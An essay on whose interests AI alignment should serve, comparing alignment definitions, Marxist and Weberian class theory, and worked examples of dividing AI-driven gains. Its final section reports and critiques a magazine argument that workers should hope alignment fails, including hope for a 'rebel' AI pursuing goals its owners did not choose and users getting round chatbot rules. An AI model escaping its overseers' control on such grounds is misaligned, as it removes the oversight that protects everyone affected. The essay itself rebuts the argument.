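# Whose interests should AI serve? AI alignment and conflicts of class and group interest

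## What it means to align AI with human interests

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals that some person or group wants it to. The field grew out of worries in the 2000s and 2010s that future machines would surpass human intelligence and escape human control. Companies that build chatbots now also use "alignment" to mean the training that makes a model helpful and keeps it from abusing anyone. Both these companies and the people worried about losing control of AI tend to speak of people in general, saying that AI should serve human values or human interests.

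People's interests conflict. A warehouse owner gains from a scheduling system that gets the same work out of fewer paid hours, while the workers lose pay. Marxist critics, who sort people into classes by whether they own productive property or must sell their labour, argue that talk of "humanity" hides such conflicts. Some alignment researchers reply that nobody's interests will count for much if people cannot control the machines. This dispute is hard to judge without knowing what "aligned with human interests" means, and researchers have used the phrase to mean several different things.

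### Which humans?

The phrase goes back at least to December 2014, when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of very capable AI, used it in a title. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) introduced "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests", by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein. In the *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014), Soares and Fallenstein called a smarter-than-human system "aligned with human interests", or simply "aligned", if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. They listed how to specify such goals formally as an open question. Yudkowsky (2015), in *AI alignment*, defined alignment research more broadly, as any work on building advanced machines such that running them produces good outcomes. In *AI alignment*, "good" is a placeholder for complicated ideas still under debate.

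Paul Christiano, one of the field's most influential researchers, used "AI alignment" to mean building systems that "robustly advance human interests" in *AI alignment topics*, an undated note on research funding. In *Aligned with Whom?*, the economists Korinek and Balwit (2022) quote a 2018 version from his website, "aligning AI systems with human interests", and point out that he did not specify which humans. They make the same criticism of several other well-known definitions. Stuart Russell wrote of objectives imperfectly aligned "with our own", and Brian Christian of models that do "what we want". Neither phrase makes clear whether "we" covers all of humanity, some representative group or a single person.

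*Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (Christiano, 2018) defines alignment relative to an identifiable party, the operator. An AI system A is aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." The emphasis is on "trying". If the system buys apples because it believes H likes them, when H in fact prefers oranges, Christiano still calls that behaviour aligned, because the system was trying to do what H wants and got a fact wrong. Better information would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned. Christiano chose this narrow definition deliberately. He thought a broader one would be defensible but would include many problems that are less urgent and probably need quite different techniques. He also conceded that "what H wants" is even less clear than "trying".

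The two formulations can give different answers when AI systems serve operators with opposing interests. Suppose a warehouse owner and the packers' union each use an AI assistant in wage talks, and each assistant tries to do what its operator wants. Both systems are aligned in Christiano's narrow sense. But the owner's assistant is working to keep wages down and the union's to push them up, so whether they advance human interests depends on whose interests one counts. The operator, H, can be anybody, so the narrow definition specifies whom the system serves but not whether the result is good for anyone else. Korinek and Balwit likewise observe that an operator may want something that does others a great deal of harm.

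Some of the vagueness is innocent, because researchers use "alignment" for different ideals. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, distinguish three. Under "task reliability", a system is aligned if it competently does what its developers intend. Under "social judiciousness", it must not create or worsen undesirable trends in society. "Takeover avoidance" concerns future systems that might pursue harmful objectives beyond human control. These ideals can conflict. For example, reducing a model's tendency to make things up helps against misinformation, but a researcher who fears takeover may object because it also makes the model more competent. In writing about takeover, "human" contrasts people with machines, so an author can use the word without having conflicts among people in mind.

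The problem is that this wording is still used outside its original context. The *AI* entry on the Alignment Forum, the main discussion site for alignment researchers, was last edited in January 2025 and defines the task as aligning AI with "human values and interests". It then describes the central worry as a system that optimises for something "unintended by its creators" and so threatens humanity. If control of a very powerful system fails, it may serve neither its creators' intentions nor humanity's interests. But for a product that a company sells today, these are plainly two different standards.

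### One request, six targets

Even with a single operator, "what H wants" can mean several things. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, set out six things an AI system could align with. An invented case shows how far they differ. A warehouse packer who is behind on her rent tells an AI assistant, "Book me as many extra shifts as you can this month." Twelve shifts are open.

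If the target is her *instructions*, the assistant books all twelve, including some that start an hour after her ordinary shift ends. Gabriel warns against this literalism with two examples. King Midas got the golden touch he asked for, and an AI agent trained to maximise its score in the boat-racing video game CoastRunners went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race.

She meant as many shifts as a person can work and still sleep, so an assistant aligned with her *expressed intentions* books seven. Gabriel considers this a hard research problem and one well worth solving. To grasp what people leave unsaid, a system may need to understand a whole culture and its institutions. But people can base their intentions on bad information, or intend to hurt someone. Very fast systems would also face choices about which their operator had formed no intention.

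The assistant could instead look at what the packer does. A preference is a ranking of one option over another. People can state their preferences or show them in their choices, and those shown in choices are called *revealed preferences*. For two years the packer has taken every Sunday-night shift on offer and never a weekday morning, so the assistant books the four Sunday nights. Behaviour is easy to record, but many different sets of goals would explain the same behaviour, and the record contains little about situations she has rarely met, such as emergencies. People also choose things that harm them, and some of their preferences are about how other people should live. Gabriel's last objection, that preferences adapt to circumstances, matters most for questions of class. He quotes the economist Amartya Sen on people who reconcile themselves to deprivation because they have known little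 else. The packer may have taken Sunday nights because her supervisor never offered her anything better, in which case the assistant was wrong to infer that she likes them.

Her *informed preferences* are what she would want if she were rational and knew the facts. She does not know that beyond three extra shifts, her housing benefit will fall by nearly as much as her pay rises. If she had known, she would have asked for three. To get this answer, the assistant has to correct her observed preferences, and somebody has to choose the correction. Informed preferences can also be harmful. Gabriel cites David Hume's view that a fully informed and consistent person may still want to injure herself or others.

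Her *interests* are what makes her life go better, whether or not she currently wants it. She has a bad back, so the best thing for her might be the two shifts at the label desk, which involve no lifting, together with a repayment plan for the rent. Gabriel sees a good deal of agreement that well-being includes health, security, food, shelter, education, autonomy, relationships and a sense of self-worth. A system that served people's interests would not help them harm themselves, which is an advantage over serving their preferences. But an assistant that overrides her request for her own good damages her autonomy, which is also part of her well-being. Interests also don't determine what people are entitled to, since stealing may be in a person's interest without being permissible. Gabriel notes that when more than one person is involved, one also needs a way to trade off their interests and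 a rule for whose interests count.

The last target is *values*, meaning that the system does what it morally ought to do, "as defined by the individual or society". Suppose the twelve shifts are open because the packer's colleagues are refusing overtime in a dispute over injuries. She believes that nobody should take work that colleagues have refused, so an assistant following her values books nothing. If it follows the values of a society that puts delivery contracts first, it may book every shift she can safely work. Gabriel prefers this target to the others because moral principles can combine a person's own direction with limits that protect third parties, and can make room for justice and rights. He identifies two difficulties, choosing the values and deciding who has the right to choose them, and looks for principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair.

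One person's request has produced answers ranging from twelve shifts to none. Gabriel set out his targets mainly for cases with one person and one AI system, but the overtime dispute also involves the colleagues and the warehouse owner, who wants all twelve shifts filled.

### The operator and everyone else

Korinek and Balwit distinguish two kinds of alignment. *Direct alignment* means that a system pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, whatever the effect on others. *Social alignment* means that it pursues goals consistent with the broader goals of society and takes account of everyone it affects. The two differ in who the principal is, which is the economist's term for a person or body on whose behalf someone else, or here an AI system, acts.

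They use "operator" for whoever creates, runs and controls the system, and acknowledge that these may be separate parties. With chatbots they usually are, since a developer trains the model, a business customer may build a product on it, and a user talks to it. Even direct alignment therefore requires specifying which party the system should be aligned with.

Direct alignment can fail when the principal works out her goals, when she conveys them to the system, or when the system turns them into actions. In Korinek and Balwit's first example, a developer called Ted builds a program to screen résumés. He wants it to be free of racial bias, so he leaves race out of the training data. But the program picks up correlates of race, such as names, addresses and schools, and makes biased decisions. This is a failure of direct alignment because the program doesn't do what Ted wanted.

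Korinek and Balwit's second example is a social network's feed. Mark builds a recommendation model to maximise user engagement. He finds that it sharply increases political polarisation but does not change course. The system did what Mark assigned it to do, so the failure is one of social alignment. In a variant later in the paper, the same model has the same effect, but Mark is dismayed by it. They count this as a direct failure because he gave the system too narrow a goal.

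The two versions differ only in Mark's attitude, and the public gets the same polarised politics in both. Likewise, if Ted had not cared about bias, his program would have been directly aligned but socially misaligned, and the same applicants would have missed out on the same jobs. The distinction therefore helps identify the remedy for a failure, but it is little help in judging how badly off the failure leaves people. When the operator is dismayed by the outcome, better engineering may be enough. When he is content, somebody has to give him a reason to change, and Korinek and Balwit look to social norms, laws and taxes to provide one.

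Korinek and Balwit describe the gap between direct and social alignment in terms of externalities, effects on people who did not agree to them and whom nobody compensates. They count lost wages among these. An AI system that replaces workers without creating enough new jobs lowers the demand for labour, and wages fall across the economy. Economists call this a pecuniary externality because it reaches people through a change in market prices. Social alignment does not rule out such a system. Korinek and Balwit think a system that creates a great deal of value but eliminates some jobs may well be worth having, provided society would choose that trade-off. Much then depends on what "society" means. Where its members disagree, Korinek and Balwit fall back on the rankings that nearly everyone shares.

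Their treatment of companies shows how much social alignment depends on which group one considers. The workers, shareholders and suppliers of a corporation, they write, form a subgroup with a clear interest in the corporation doing well, and an AI system that serves this collective interest is socially aligned at the level of the corporation. This is reasonable enough when the firm is competing with a rival for market share, but much less so if it wins by cutting its own workers' pay. A Marxist would say that the conflict is within the corporation, between the shareholders and the workers. The definition of social alignment allows for this view, since the workers are among the people the system affects, but the phrase "the interest of the corporation" makes the conflict easy to overlook.

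### Where human judgements enter

In current language models, much of what "aligned" means in practice comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model first learns to predict how text continues, which does not by itself make it useful or safe to talk to. The developer then has it write two answers to the same prompt, and a rater, a person paid to compare or grade answers, picks the better one. The developer trains a second model on many of these choices so that it can score new answers as a rater probably would, then adjusts the first model until it produces answers that the second scores highly. Human judgement enters when the developer picks the raters, the prompts and the criteria for "better", and again when the raters choose between answers. In some newer methods, the developer trains the model directly on the comparisons, without a scoring model, or has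 another language model do the rating.

In Gabriel's terms, RLHF aims at preferences, specifically raters' preferences about answers that other people will read. Ouyang and colleagues, who used the method on OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2022, acknowledged that they had aligned the model to the preferences of "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)" and not to human values more broadly.

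Such frankness seems to be rare. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) quote the remark in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a study of how alignment researchers write about values. They started with four much-cited "seed" papers, collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them, and sorted these by citation count. After discarding those that mentioned value alignment only in passing, they read and annotated 94. Of these, 79% neither defined nor described what they meant by values, 82% used preferences in place of values, and 91% named no specific group of people whose values the AI should follow.

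The 82% partly reflects the choice of seed papers. Three of the four, including Ouyang and colleagues' paper, are about learning from human preferences or feedback, and papers that cite them will tend to work with preferences too. A sample built around, say, legal or human-rights approaches to AI would surely have given a lower number.

The annotators also often disagreed with each other. Smart and colleagues put overall agreement at around 85%, but the fifteen questions in their own table average about 70%. Annotators agreed only 51% of the time on whether a paper treats values as fixed or changing. The 79% figure comes from the question of whether a paper defines value at all, on which two annotators differed about one time in four. On that question, Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance (0 is chance level, 1 is perfect), was only 0.22. The 91% figure seems more reliable, since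 agreement on the two questions about whose values a paper means was 80% and 87%. Kappa was again low, at 0.30, but it tends to be low whenever nearly every item gets the same answer. Smart and colleagues also report that 29 of the 94 papers gave the number of raters and that 77% of the papers with human raters did not. These figures cannot both be right, because the second leaves at most 22 papers that did.

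The exact percentages are uncertain, but only a very large error would overturn the finding that most of these papers do not specify whose values AI should be aligned with. A researcher may leave the question out because someone else can answer it later. Burns and colleagues (2023), whom Smart and colleagues quote, say they need not settle hard philosophical questions about human values first. Their goal is to align a superhuman AI researcher well enough to avoid catastrophe. Smart and colleagues reply that each delay entrenches current habits of design and evaluation, until a narrow idea of value becomes normal. Neither side has shown that its order of work is right. The answer depends largely on whether people could still settle the disagreement on fair terms later, or whether the delay already favours one party.

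## When interests conflict and when people only disagree

Whether a delay favours one party depends on what they are arguing about. If they dispute a fact, waiting may help, since more evidence can come in. If they dispute who should get the money a new machine earns, whoever receives it in the meantime gains from the delay. The term "human disagreement" covers both cases, as well as people who know the same facts and have nothing to gain at each other's expense but care about different things.

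### Beliefs, values and interests

Suppose a warehouse owner wants to install an AI system that directs each packer along the aisles. The packers' union expects more injuries because the system will raise the pace, while the owner expects fewer because the packers will walk less. Injury records from warehouses that already use the system could settle this difference in belief. Two packers with the same job and pay also disagree about whether the system should track their every step. One finds the tracking degrading, and the other doesn't mind it. Both know exactly what the system records, but they value privacy differently.

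The system also saves a thousand paid hours a month. The owner can cut the packers' hours and keep the wages he saves, or he can shorten their working day for the same pay. What makes one side better off makes the other worse off, so their interests would conflict even if they agreed on every fact and every moral principle.

A rough way to tell these cases apart is to imagine that the parties learn all the facts and then swap places. If learning the facts ends the dispute, it was about beliefs. If the owner would take the packers' side after becoming a packer, it was about interests. If a packer who hates tracking would still hate it as the owner, it was about values. The test is rough because people's positions also shape their values, and an owner who has never worked under tracking may not have thought much about privacy.

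In the 1940s the American philosopher C. L. Stevenson drew a related distinction, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* describes. People disagree in *belief* when their beliefs cannot all be true and at least one of them wants to settle the question. They disagree in *attitude* when their desires or plans cannot all be fulfilled and they want to resolve the conflict. One of Stevenson's examples was a wage dispute. The union wants higher wages and the company opposes them, but they may also disagree about how far living costs have risen, or how much the company could pay and still make a profit. An accountant could answer the question about profit without resolving the disagreement over wages.

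"Attitude" is too broad for questions of class, though. Stevenson also applied the term to a dispute between a museum curator who wants to buy contemporary pictures and some of his advisers, who prefer old masters, and neither side need gain financially by winning. *Conflict of interest and value dissensus*, an article on the sociology of conflict, gives a narrower definition that fits the wage dispute better. Under this definition, two parties have a conflict of interest when they prefer different ways of distributing a scarce resource. But the definition still depends on preferences, and two groups can have opposed interests before either group notices.

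In *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026) argue that a universally moral AI is an ill-defined idea because human morality is plural and depends on context and history. That may be right about values, but moral agreement would not remove the conflict in the warehouse. Even if the owner and the packers all believed that each side may press for whatever the law allows, they would still want different wages.

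Better information can end a dispute about facts and also intensify a conflict of interest. Suppose the union asks for no raise because it believes the warehouse barely breaks even. Then the owner publishes accounts that show a large profit. The two sides now agree about the profit, so the union demands a share of it. If the accounts had shown a loss, the union might have dropped a demand instead. The two sides' interests were opposed in both cases, and the accounts changed only how much the union knew about them.

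Survey experiments on income and redistribution suggest that people react less predictably than this. In *Richer (and Holier) Than Thou?*, Karadja, Möllerström and Seim (2017) found that most people thought they were poorer, relative to others, than they were. When the researchers told some respondents their true position, those who were richer than they had thought wanted less redistribution, as one would expect if people follow their interests once they know them. But the effect came from people who already leaned to the right, saw taxes as economically distorting and believed that effort rather than luck brings success, so the information seems to have mattered only in combination with those existing views.

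For *Why Are Relatively Poor People Not More Supportive of Redistribution?* (2021), Hoy and Mager surveyed over 30,000 people in ten countries and told half of them where they stood in the national income distribution. People who learned that they were poorer than they had thought became less concerned about inequality and no more favourable to redistribution. In Spain, according to the American Economic Association, 78.5% of the uninformed group said the income gap was too large, against 70.6% of the informed group. Hoy and Mager suggest that people use their own living standard as a benchmark for what is acceptable for others. These results don't show how a union would behave if it saw an employer's accounts, which are a different kind of information from a person's income rank. But they do count against the assumption that poorer people, once informed, will press their interests.

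Political theorists disagree about whether public discussion should bring such conflicts into the open. In *Conflict and Self-Interest in Deliberation*, Mansbridge argues that it should, while also looking for common ground. She opposes a tradition, represented by Jürgen Habermas's early work, that bases the legitimacy of laws on reasoned agreement about the common good and treats bargaining between organised interests as a decline. In her view, a decision supposedly made for the common good is not legitimate if people reached it by ignoring conflicting interests, and if a conflict remains after discussion has clarified it, the parties have to negotiate or vote.

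Values and interests also affect each other. Druckman reports experimental support for the idea that different values intensify conflicts over interests. For example, an owner and a union that only want money can compromise on an amount. Compromise is much harder if the owner believes that the gains from a machine belong by right to whoever paid for it, and the packers believe that the gains belong to the people who do the work.

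### What Marx and Weber meant by class

The critics who say that AI serves one class need a definition of class. The two main traditions in sociology go back to Karl Marx and Max Weber, whose explicit writings on the concept are "fragmentary and incomplete", as Erik Olin Wright noted in *The Shadow of Exploitation in Weber’s Class Analysis* (2000). Wright, an American sociologist who tried to put Marxist class theory on firmer foundations, is a useful guide to both.

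For Marxists, class depends on ownership of the means of production, meaning the land, machines and other resources people use to produce things. Wright (2004), in *Foundations of a Neo-Marxist Class Analysis*, describes class in terms of unequal rights and powers over these resources and the income from using them. A capitalist puts machines to work, hires people to run them, directs the work and takes the profit, so someone who only collects old machines is not a capitalist. Workers in capitalist societies own their ability to work and have to sell it for a living.

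The Weberian tradition focuses on a person's position in the market. Property and skills give people more or less bargaining capacity when they buy and sell, which affects their income and their chances in life. Wright thinks Marxists and Weberians sort people by much the same criteria, but Marxists also look at what happens inside the workplace, where the employer directs the workers and tries to get effort out of them.

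The definitions diverge when applied to workers at an AI company. Such a company might employ an engineer whose rare skills let her command a very high salary, and a rater who earns a small fee for each comparison of two answers. Their market positions are very different. On the Marxist definition, both are working class because they sell their labour to a firm that owns the data centre and the models, although Wright would place them in different *strata*, or layers, of that class. If an AI system learned to do the engineer's job, her market position would collapse, but her relation to the data centre would not change, because she never owned any of it.

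### Exploitation at an AI firm

Marxists claim that owners and workers have opposed interests because owners exploit workers. Wright's definition of exploitation has three conditions, all of which must hold:

1. The material welfare of the exploiters causally depends on the material deprivation of the exploited.
2. This dependence rests on excluding the exploited from certain productive resources.
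3. The exclusion benefits the exploiters because it enables them to appropriate the labour effort of the exploited.

In a hypothetical AI firm that makes a profit, exclusion is the easiest condition to establish, because property law lets the firm stop its staff from using the chips and models for themselves. A rater who has compared answers for a year has no claim on the scoring model that her comparisons helped to train. Releasing the firm's models openly would weaken this exclusion, but she would still lack a data centre. The firm also appropriates labour effort, because it pays engineers and raters for their work but keeps the model they produce, and can go on selling its answers after they leave.

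It is less obvious that the owners' welfare depends on the workers' deprivation. The rater took the job because it was better than her alternatives, so both sides gained. Wright replies in *Class, Exploitation, and Economic Rents* that both sides can gain from an exchange even when one side increases its gain by reducing the other's. He quotes a remark, attributed to the British economist Joan Robinson, that the only thing worse for workers than being exploited is not being exploited.

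Wright uses a test from John Roemer, who asks what would happen if workers could leave the capitalist economy, each taking an equal share of its capital. If the workers would be better off and the capitalists worse off, the capitalists' welfare comes at the workers' expense. The test gives a clear result for the AI firm, because staff who owned a share of the data centre and the models would collect part of the profit that now goes to the shareholders.

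But Roemer's test is rather easy to pass. Almost anyone would be better off with a share of somebody else's property, even if the owner bought it with savings from her own wages. The test also assumes the data centre already exists, but investors who expected to hand over shares might never have built it. Passing the test shows that the interests are opposed, but not that the owners have done anything wrong. Wright acknowledges that "exploitation" is a morally loaded term and that using it affirms an egalitarian criticism of capitalism. He also thinks people who reject his egalitarianism can still use his account of class, and this seems right.

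Aage Sørensen, the sociologist Wright was replying to, wanted to define exploitation in terms of *economic rent*, the income from an asset beyond what it would earn under perfect competition. By this definition, an AI firm exploits people if it can charge high prices because few rivals have enough chips. Competition would end the exploitation, whatever happened to wages. Less productive union members would also be exploiters if their union won them more than the competitive wage. Sørensen admitted that such conclusions were counterintuitive, and added that modern societies need some rents to give their poorest members a decent life. Wright objected that even under perfect competition, owners can choose whether to consume or invest their capital, a choice workers don't have because they own no capital.

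Wright also objects that Sørensen's definition leaves out exploiters' need for the people they exploit. Workers always keep some control over their own effort, so employers have to spend money on supervision or on winning their consent, and this gives workers a form of power. If an AI system does the raters' work, the firm no longer needs their effort and the third condition fails. Wright calls what remains "nonexploitative economic oppression", in which one group gains by excluding another from resources but has no use for its labour.

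Wright gives the example of European settlers, who took land from indigenous people in both South Africa and North America. In South Africa the settlers depended on indigenous labour, on farms and later in mines, while in North America they mostly did not and could respond to resistance with genocide. The comparison is extreme for an office or a warehouse, but it shows why an end to exploitation in Wright's sense could leave workers worse off.

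### Dividing 120

Opposed interests are compatible with common ones. Imagine a firm that produces 100 a year, of which the workers get 60 in wages and the owners 40 in profit. The firm adopts an AI system and output rises to 120. The extra output could lead to either of two splits, among others:

| | Wages | Profit | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Split X | 50 | 70 | 120 |
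| Split Y | 70 | 50 | 120 |

Both classes are better off under Y than at the start. The owners prefer X, which would give them 20 more than Y, while the workers would rather have no AI system than X. Owners and workers therefore both want to raise output, but their interests conflict over how to divide it. Any division that gives the workers between 60 and 80 leaves both classes better off than before, and within that range each class can gain only what the other loses. The claim that AI benefits everyone is true only under Y, although the technology and the output are the same under X.

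Economists have two standard tests for such changes. A *Pareto improvement* makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. Treating each class as one party, Y is a Pareto improvement on the start, but X is not, because the workers lose 10 under X. The test cannot rank X and Y against each other, since moving from either one to the other makes somebody worse off.

The *Kaldor-Hicks test*, named after the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, is more permissive. A change passes if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers and still come out ahead. Under X, the owners gain 30 and the workers lose 10. The owners could pay the workers 10 and keep 20, so X passes. But the test doesn't require them to pay, and the workers are still left with 50. If the owners paid them 20, the result would be Y. When only money counts and payments cost nothing to make, a change passes if it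 raises total output. Both X and Y pass, and the test doesn't rank one above the other.

The usual defence of the Kaldor-Hicks test is that different people win and lose from different changes. A society that adopts every change that passes will grow richer, and in the long run most people should gain overall. This is plausible if losses fall more or less at random, but much less so if the same class loses each time, as a Marxist expects.

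The owners could also object that the example treats the output of 120 as fixed. Perhaps the profit of 70 under X would pay for new machines that raise output to 150, and wages could then recover, whereas under Y output would stay at 120. If so, the workers might have an interest in accepting X for a while. This is a factual claim, and the union can check how much of its profits the firm has reinvested in the past. But the owners have reason to make the claim whether or not it is true, and Marxists would suspect ideology, ideas that present one group's interest as everyone's.

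Social alignment, in which an AI system takes account of everyone it affects, doesn't settle the matter either. Korinek and Balwit describe it using *social welfare functions*, rules that score each outcome by how good it is for society. One such rule adds up everyone's consumption, regardless of who gets it. If people consume what they earn, X and Y score equally under this rule. Another rule scores outcomes only by how well the worst-off person fares, so Y scores higher if the workers are poorer than the owners.

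A third rule adds up people's welfare and assumes that extra money matters less to the rich. Suppose there are ten workers and one owner, and that welfare rises with the natural logarithm of income. The total is then about 21.6 before the AI system, 20.3 under X and 23.4 under Y, so by this rule X is worse than having no AI system. A developer who says that a system maximises social welfare has chosen a welfare function, and so has taken a position on how income should be divided between the classes.

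Falling back on widely shared rankings, as Korinek and Balwit do, doesn't help here. Owners and workers can agree that Y is better than the starting point but disagree about whether X is better than Y. An AI system that helped the owners get X instead of Y would contradict no shared ranking, so it would not violate social alignment as Korinek and Balwit define it, unless there were so few owners that the workers' view counted as near-universal agreement.

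### Managers, shareholders and pensioners

People do not divide neatly into owners and workers. Managers give orders but draw a salary, many employees hold shares through a pension fund, and the self-employed work for themselves. Wright (1984) wrote in *A General Framework for the Analysis of Class Structure* that the large middle class was an "embarrassment" to Marxists and the basis of one of their critics' principal arguments.

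Wright's answer was to describe such people by their mixture of rights and powers. Managers can hire and fire, as owners do, but they generally cannot sell the factory and spend the money, and the owners can dismiss them. Wright calls this a "contradictory location". A factory worker who is also a self-employed carpenter, or who owns shares, has two class locations at once. Interests also depend on prospects, so a trainee who works beside the packers but expects to become a manager has different interests from someone who expects to pack boxes until retirement.

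Moving from Y to X takes 20 out of wages and adds 20 to profit, so a person who receives both gains if her share of the profit is larger than her share of the wage bill. A manager who receives 2% of wages and 5% of the profit loses 0.4 and gains 1, so she should prefer X. A packer who receives 1% of wages and, through a pension fund, 0.1% of the profit loses 0.2 and gains only 0.02.

A pension fund that owned a tenth of the firm would return to the workers as a whole 2 of the 20 they lose in wages. They would be better off under X than at the start only if they owned more than a third of the firm, and even then they would do better under Y. So the existence of pension funds does not refute the class theorist, but a large enough change in share ownership would remove much of the conflict. A retired packer who lives entirely on her pension has no wages to lose, so this calculation does not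 apply to her.

Self-employed people fit the scheme less well. A freelance translator who owns her computer and rents an AI model by the month has no employer to appropriate her effort. If the AI company doubles its price, it gains at her expense, but the conflict is between a seller and a buyer. Weber's idea of market position describes her situation better than Marx's idea of class does.

### Nation, race, gender and generation

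Someone still has to divide the 70 among the people who live only on wages. Under Y, the firm might pay 65 to engineers in a rich country and 5 to raters in a poor one. It might pay men more than women for similar work, or keep its older staff and stop hiring young people. Another 5 is worth the same to the raters whether it comes from the profit or from the engineers' salaries. The arithmetic alone is no reason to treat class as more important than nation, race, gender or generation.

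Wright replies that race and gender may affect people's lives mainly by allocating them to class positions. If a company mostly hires men as managers and women as raters, much of the inequality between the sexes comes from the jobs they hold. But he accepts that this is an empirical matter. In a society where race, sex or religion determined how people made their living and ownership hardly mattered, class would explain little. It would also explain little if everyone received a basic income large enough for a decent life, because what people own would then have less effect on what they get. He notes that few Marxist scholars still defend strong versions of the claim that class comes first.

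Families also complicate class interests. A typist married to a corporate manager has one class position through her own job and another through her household, and her interests depend on both. If a young packer lived with a retired shareholder, their family would combine a conflict between generations with a conflict between classes.

Wright gives a reason to think class conflict is different in kind from other conflicts. Two workers who compete for the same job are rivals only until one of them finds another job. Owners and workers must keep dealing with each other because the owners need the workers' continuing effort, and in his account the antagonism is built into that relation. This would explain why class conflicts persist, but it doesn't show that they are the largest conflicts in a given person's life. For the rater in the poor country, the right to move to the rich one might be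 worth more than her entire share of the firm's profit.

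## The Marxist argument that "humanity" conceals class conflict

Marxist distrust of the word "humanity" goes back at least to the mid-1840s, when Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels wrote the manuscripts that editors later published as *The German Ideology*. In them, Marx and Engels attacked German philosophers who wrote about "Man" in general.

### The interest of all members of society

According to *The German Ideology*, a class that replaces an earlier ruling class has to present "its interest as the common interest of all the members of society" to get what it wants. Marx and Engels thought that honour and loyalty had been the dominant ideas under the aristocracy, and freedom and equality under the bourgeoisie, the owners of capital. For example, a French manufacturer of the 1780s who wanted to get rid of guild rules and noble privileges would have won few allies by asking for higher profits,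 so he might have called for liberty for everyone.

Marx and Engels did not think such people were lying, since the ruling class mostly believes its own story. They also thought the story was partly true at first. While a class is still rising, its interest is close to that of the other classes out of power, and many of their members gain from its victory. Its separate interest develops later. On this theory, an AI company that promises to benefit all of humanity could be sincere and, for a time, right. Marx and Engels would expect the promise to become less true once the company's position was secure.

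The passage comes from unfinished manuscripts that editors called the "Feuerbach" chapter. Carver and Blank, who translated them in *Marx and Engels's "German ideology" Manuscripts*, consider that label misleading because the manuscripts are a set of fragments in which Marx and Engels corrected and sometimes argued with each other. It is safer to read the passage as a hypothesis about how ruling classes talk than as a worked-out theory.

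The same idea soon appeared in a slogan. The League of the Just, an organisation of German workers living abroad, had the slogan "All men are brothers". In 1847 it became the Communist League, and Engels recalled in an 1885 history that "Working men of all countries, unite!" replaced the old slogan. Unlike the old slogan, the new one excluded the factory owner, though Engels himself emphasised that it made the struggle international.

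In a more dramatic version published by Sublation Magazine, a left-wing online magazine, Marx was due to speak to a group of utopian socialists but refused until somebody took down a banner reading "For the brotherhood of all men". The article gives no source for the story, which may be an embellished version of the change of motto. The article's argument about AI doesn't depend on the story.

### A case for failed alignment

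The article was a response to an open letter of March 2023, which called on AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023) put the number of signatures at over 1,100 within days, including those of several philosophers and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The Sublation writer expected little from a ban that capitalists would impose on themselves, and thought that the left should not simply demand stricter regulation, as it usually does. The part about alignment is short and amounts to this:

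1. People who work on alignment describe it as making AI serve "our" interests, as if humanity had a common interest.
2. Humanity is in fact divided into classes with opposed interests.
3. The people who own AI systems decide what to align them with, and they want profit.
4. A successfully aligned system will therefore serve the owners and work against the workers.
5. Workers should therefore hope that alignment fails.

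One need not be a Marxist to accept that companies align their products with profit in mind. Jessica Dai, writing in the technology magazine Reboot, argued that so-called alignment research was mostly solving the old problem of "building a product that people will pay for". A commenter on *ChatGPT's misalignment isn't what you think*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used the term "alignment failure" only for the gap between what OpenAI tried to do and what it managed to do. The commenter attributed the gap between OpenAI's aims and the good of humanity to ordinary organisational stupidity. The Sublation writer would say that stupidity is not the cause, because a company that restricts its chatbot to avoid offending customers is doing what its owners want.

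Classes do have opposed interests in many cases, but the argument works only if owners and workers have no common interest that an aligned system could serve. In the firm from the previous section, both classes wanted AI to raise output, even though they disagreed about how to divide the gain. The Sublation article mentions a simpler case, in which a chatbot might tell people how to make mustard gas from kitchen ingredients. A warehouse packer has as much reason as the warehouse owner to want the chatbot to refuse.

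Marx's own writings leave room for interests that classes share. He and Engels wrote that people who divide up work among themselves have a communal interest that exists "in reality", and not only in the imagination, because they depend on each other. In *Manifesto of the Communist Party*, they also allowed that a class struggle can end in "the common ruin of the contending classes". Avoiding common ruin is clearly in the interest of all those classes, and it is the shared interest that many alignment researchers have in mind.

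A Marxist can reply that an owner serves a shared interest only as far as it is profitable. Suppose a scheduling system sometimes sends two forklifts down the same aisle. Collisions damage stock, so the owner has the fault corrected. If the system also wears out the packers' backs over ten years, and most packers leave before then, the owner has no such reason to change it. He can call the system safe for humans because he fixed the forklift fault, and the word "humans" makes it easy to overlook the packers' injuries. This is a good reply, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the article's. It gives us reason to ask which shared interests an owner has a motive to serve, but not to reject alignment as such.

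The owners also have conflicting interests among themselves. *The German Ideology* argues that individuals form a class only insofar as they have to fight another class together, and that otherwise they compete with each other. An AI company can profit by selling the packers' union an assistant that bargains well against the warehouse owner. A Marxist would answer that the warehouse owner can pay for a better assistant, and that the AI company collects from both sides and sets the terms for both. That seems right, but it shows only that owners have an advantage, which a well-funded union could reduce.

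The writer also distrusts effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and particularly those around Eliezer Yudkowsky. The argument from profit does not fit this group. The writer objects that they are consequentialists, who judge acts only by their results, and so might accept almost any atrocity if it did more good than harm in the long run. Whether or not this description is fair, the objection is to a moral theory and would apply equally if the people who held it were poor.

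The conclusion that workers should hope alignment fails depends on what "failure" means. Many of the writer's examples are restrictions on ChatGPT, such as its refusal to tell a story in which the villain wins. If alignment fails in this sense, users get round the company's rules and have more say over what the system does, and workers may well benefit. But the writer also hopes that failed alignment "at least gives a chance of a rebel with a cause". Such a system would pursue goals its owners did not choose, and those goals need not favour workers.

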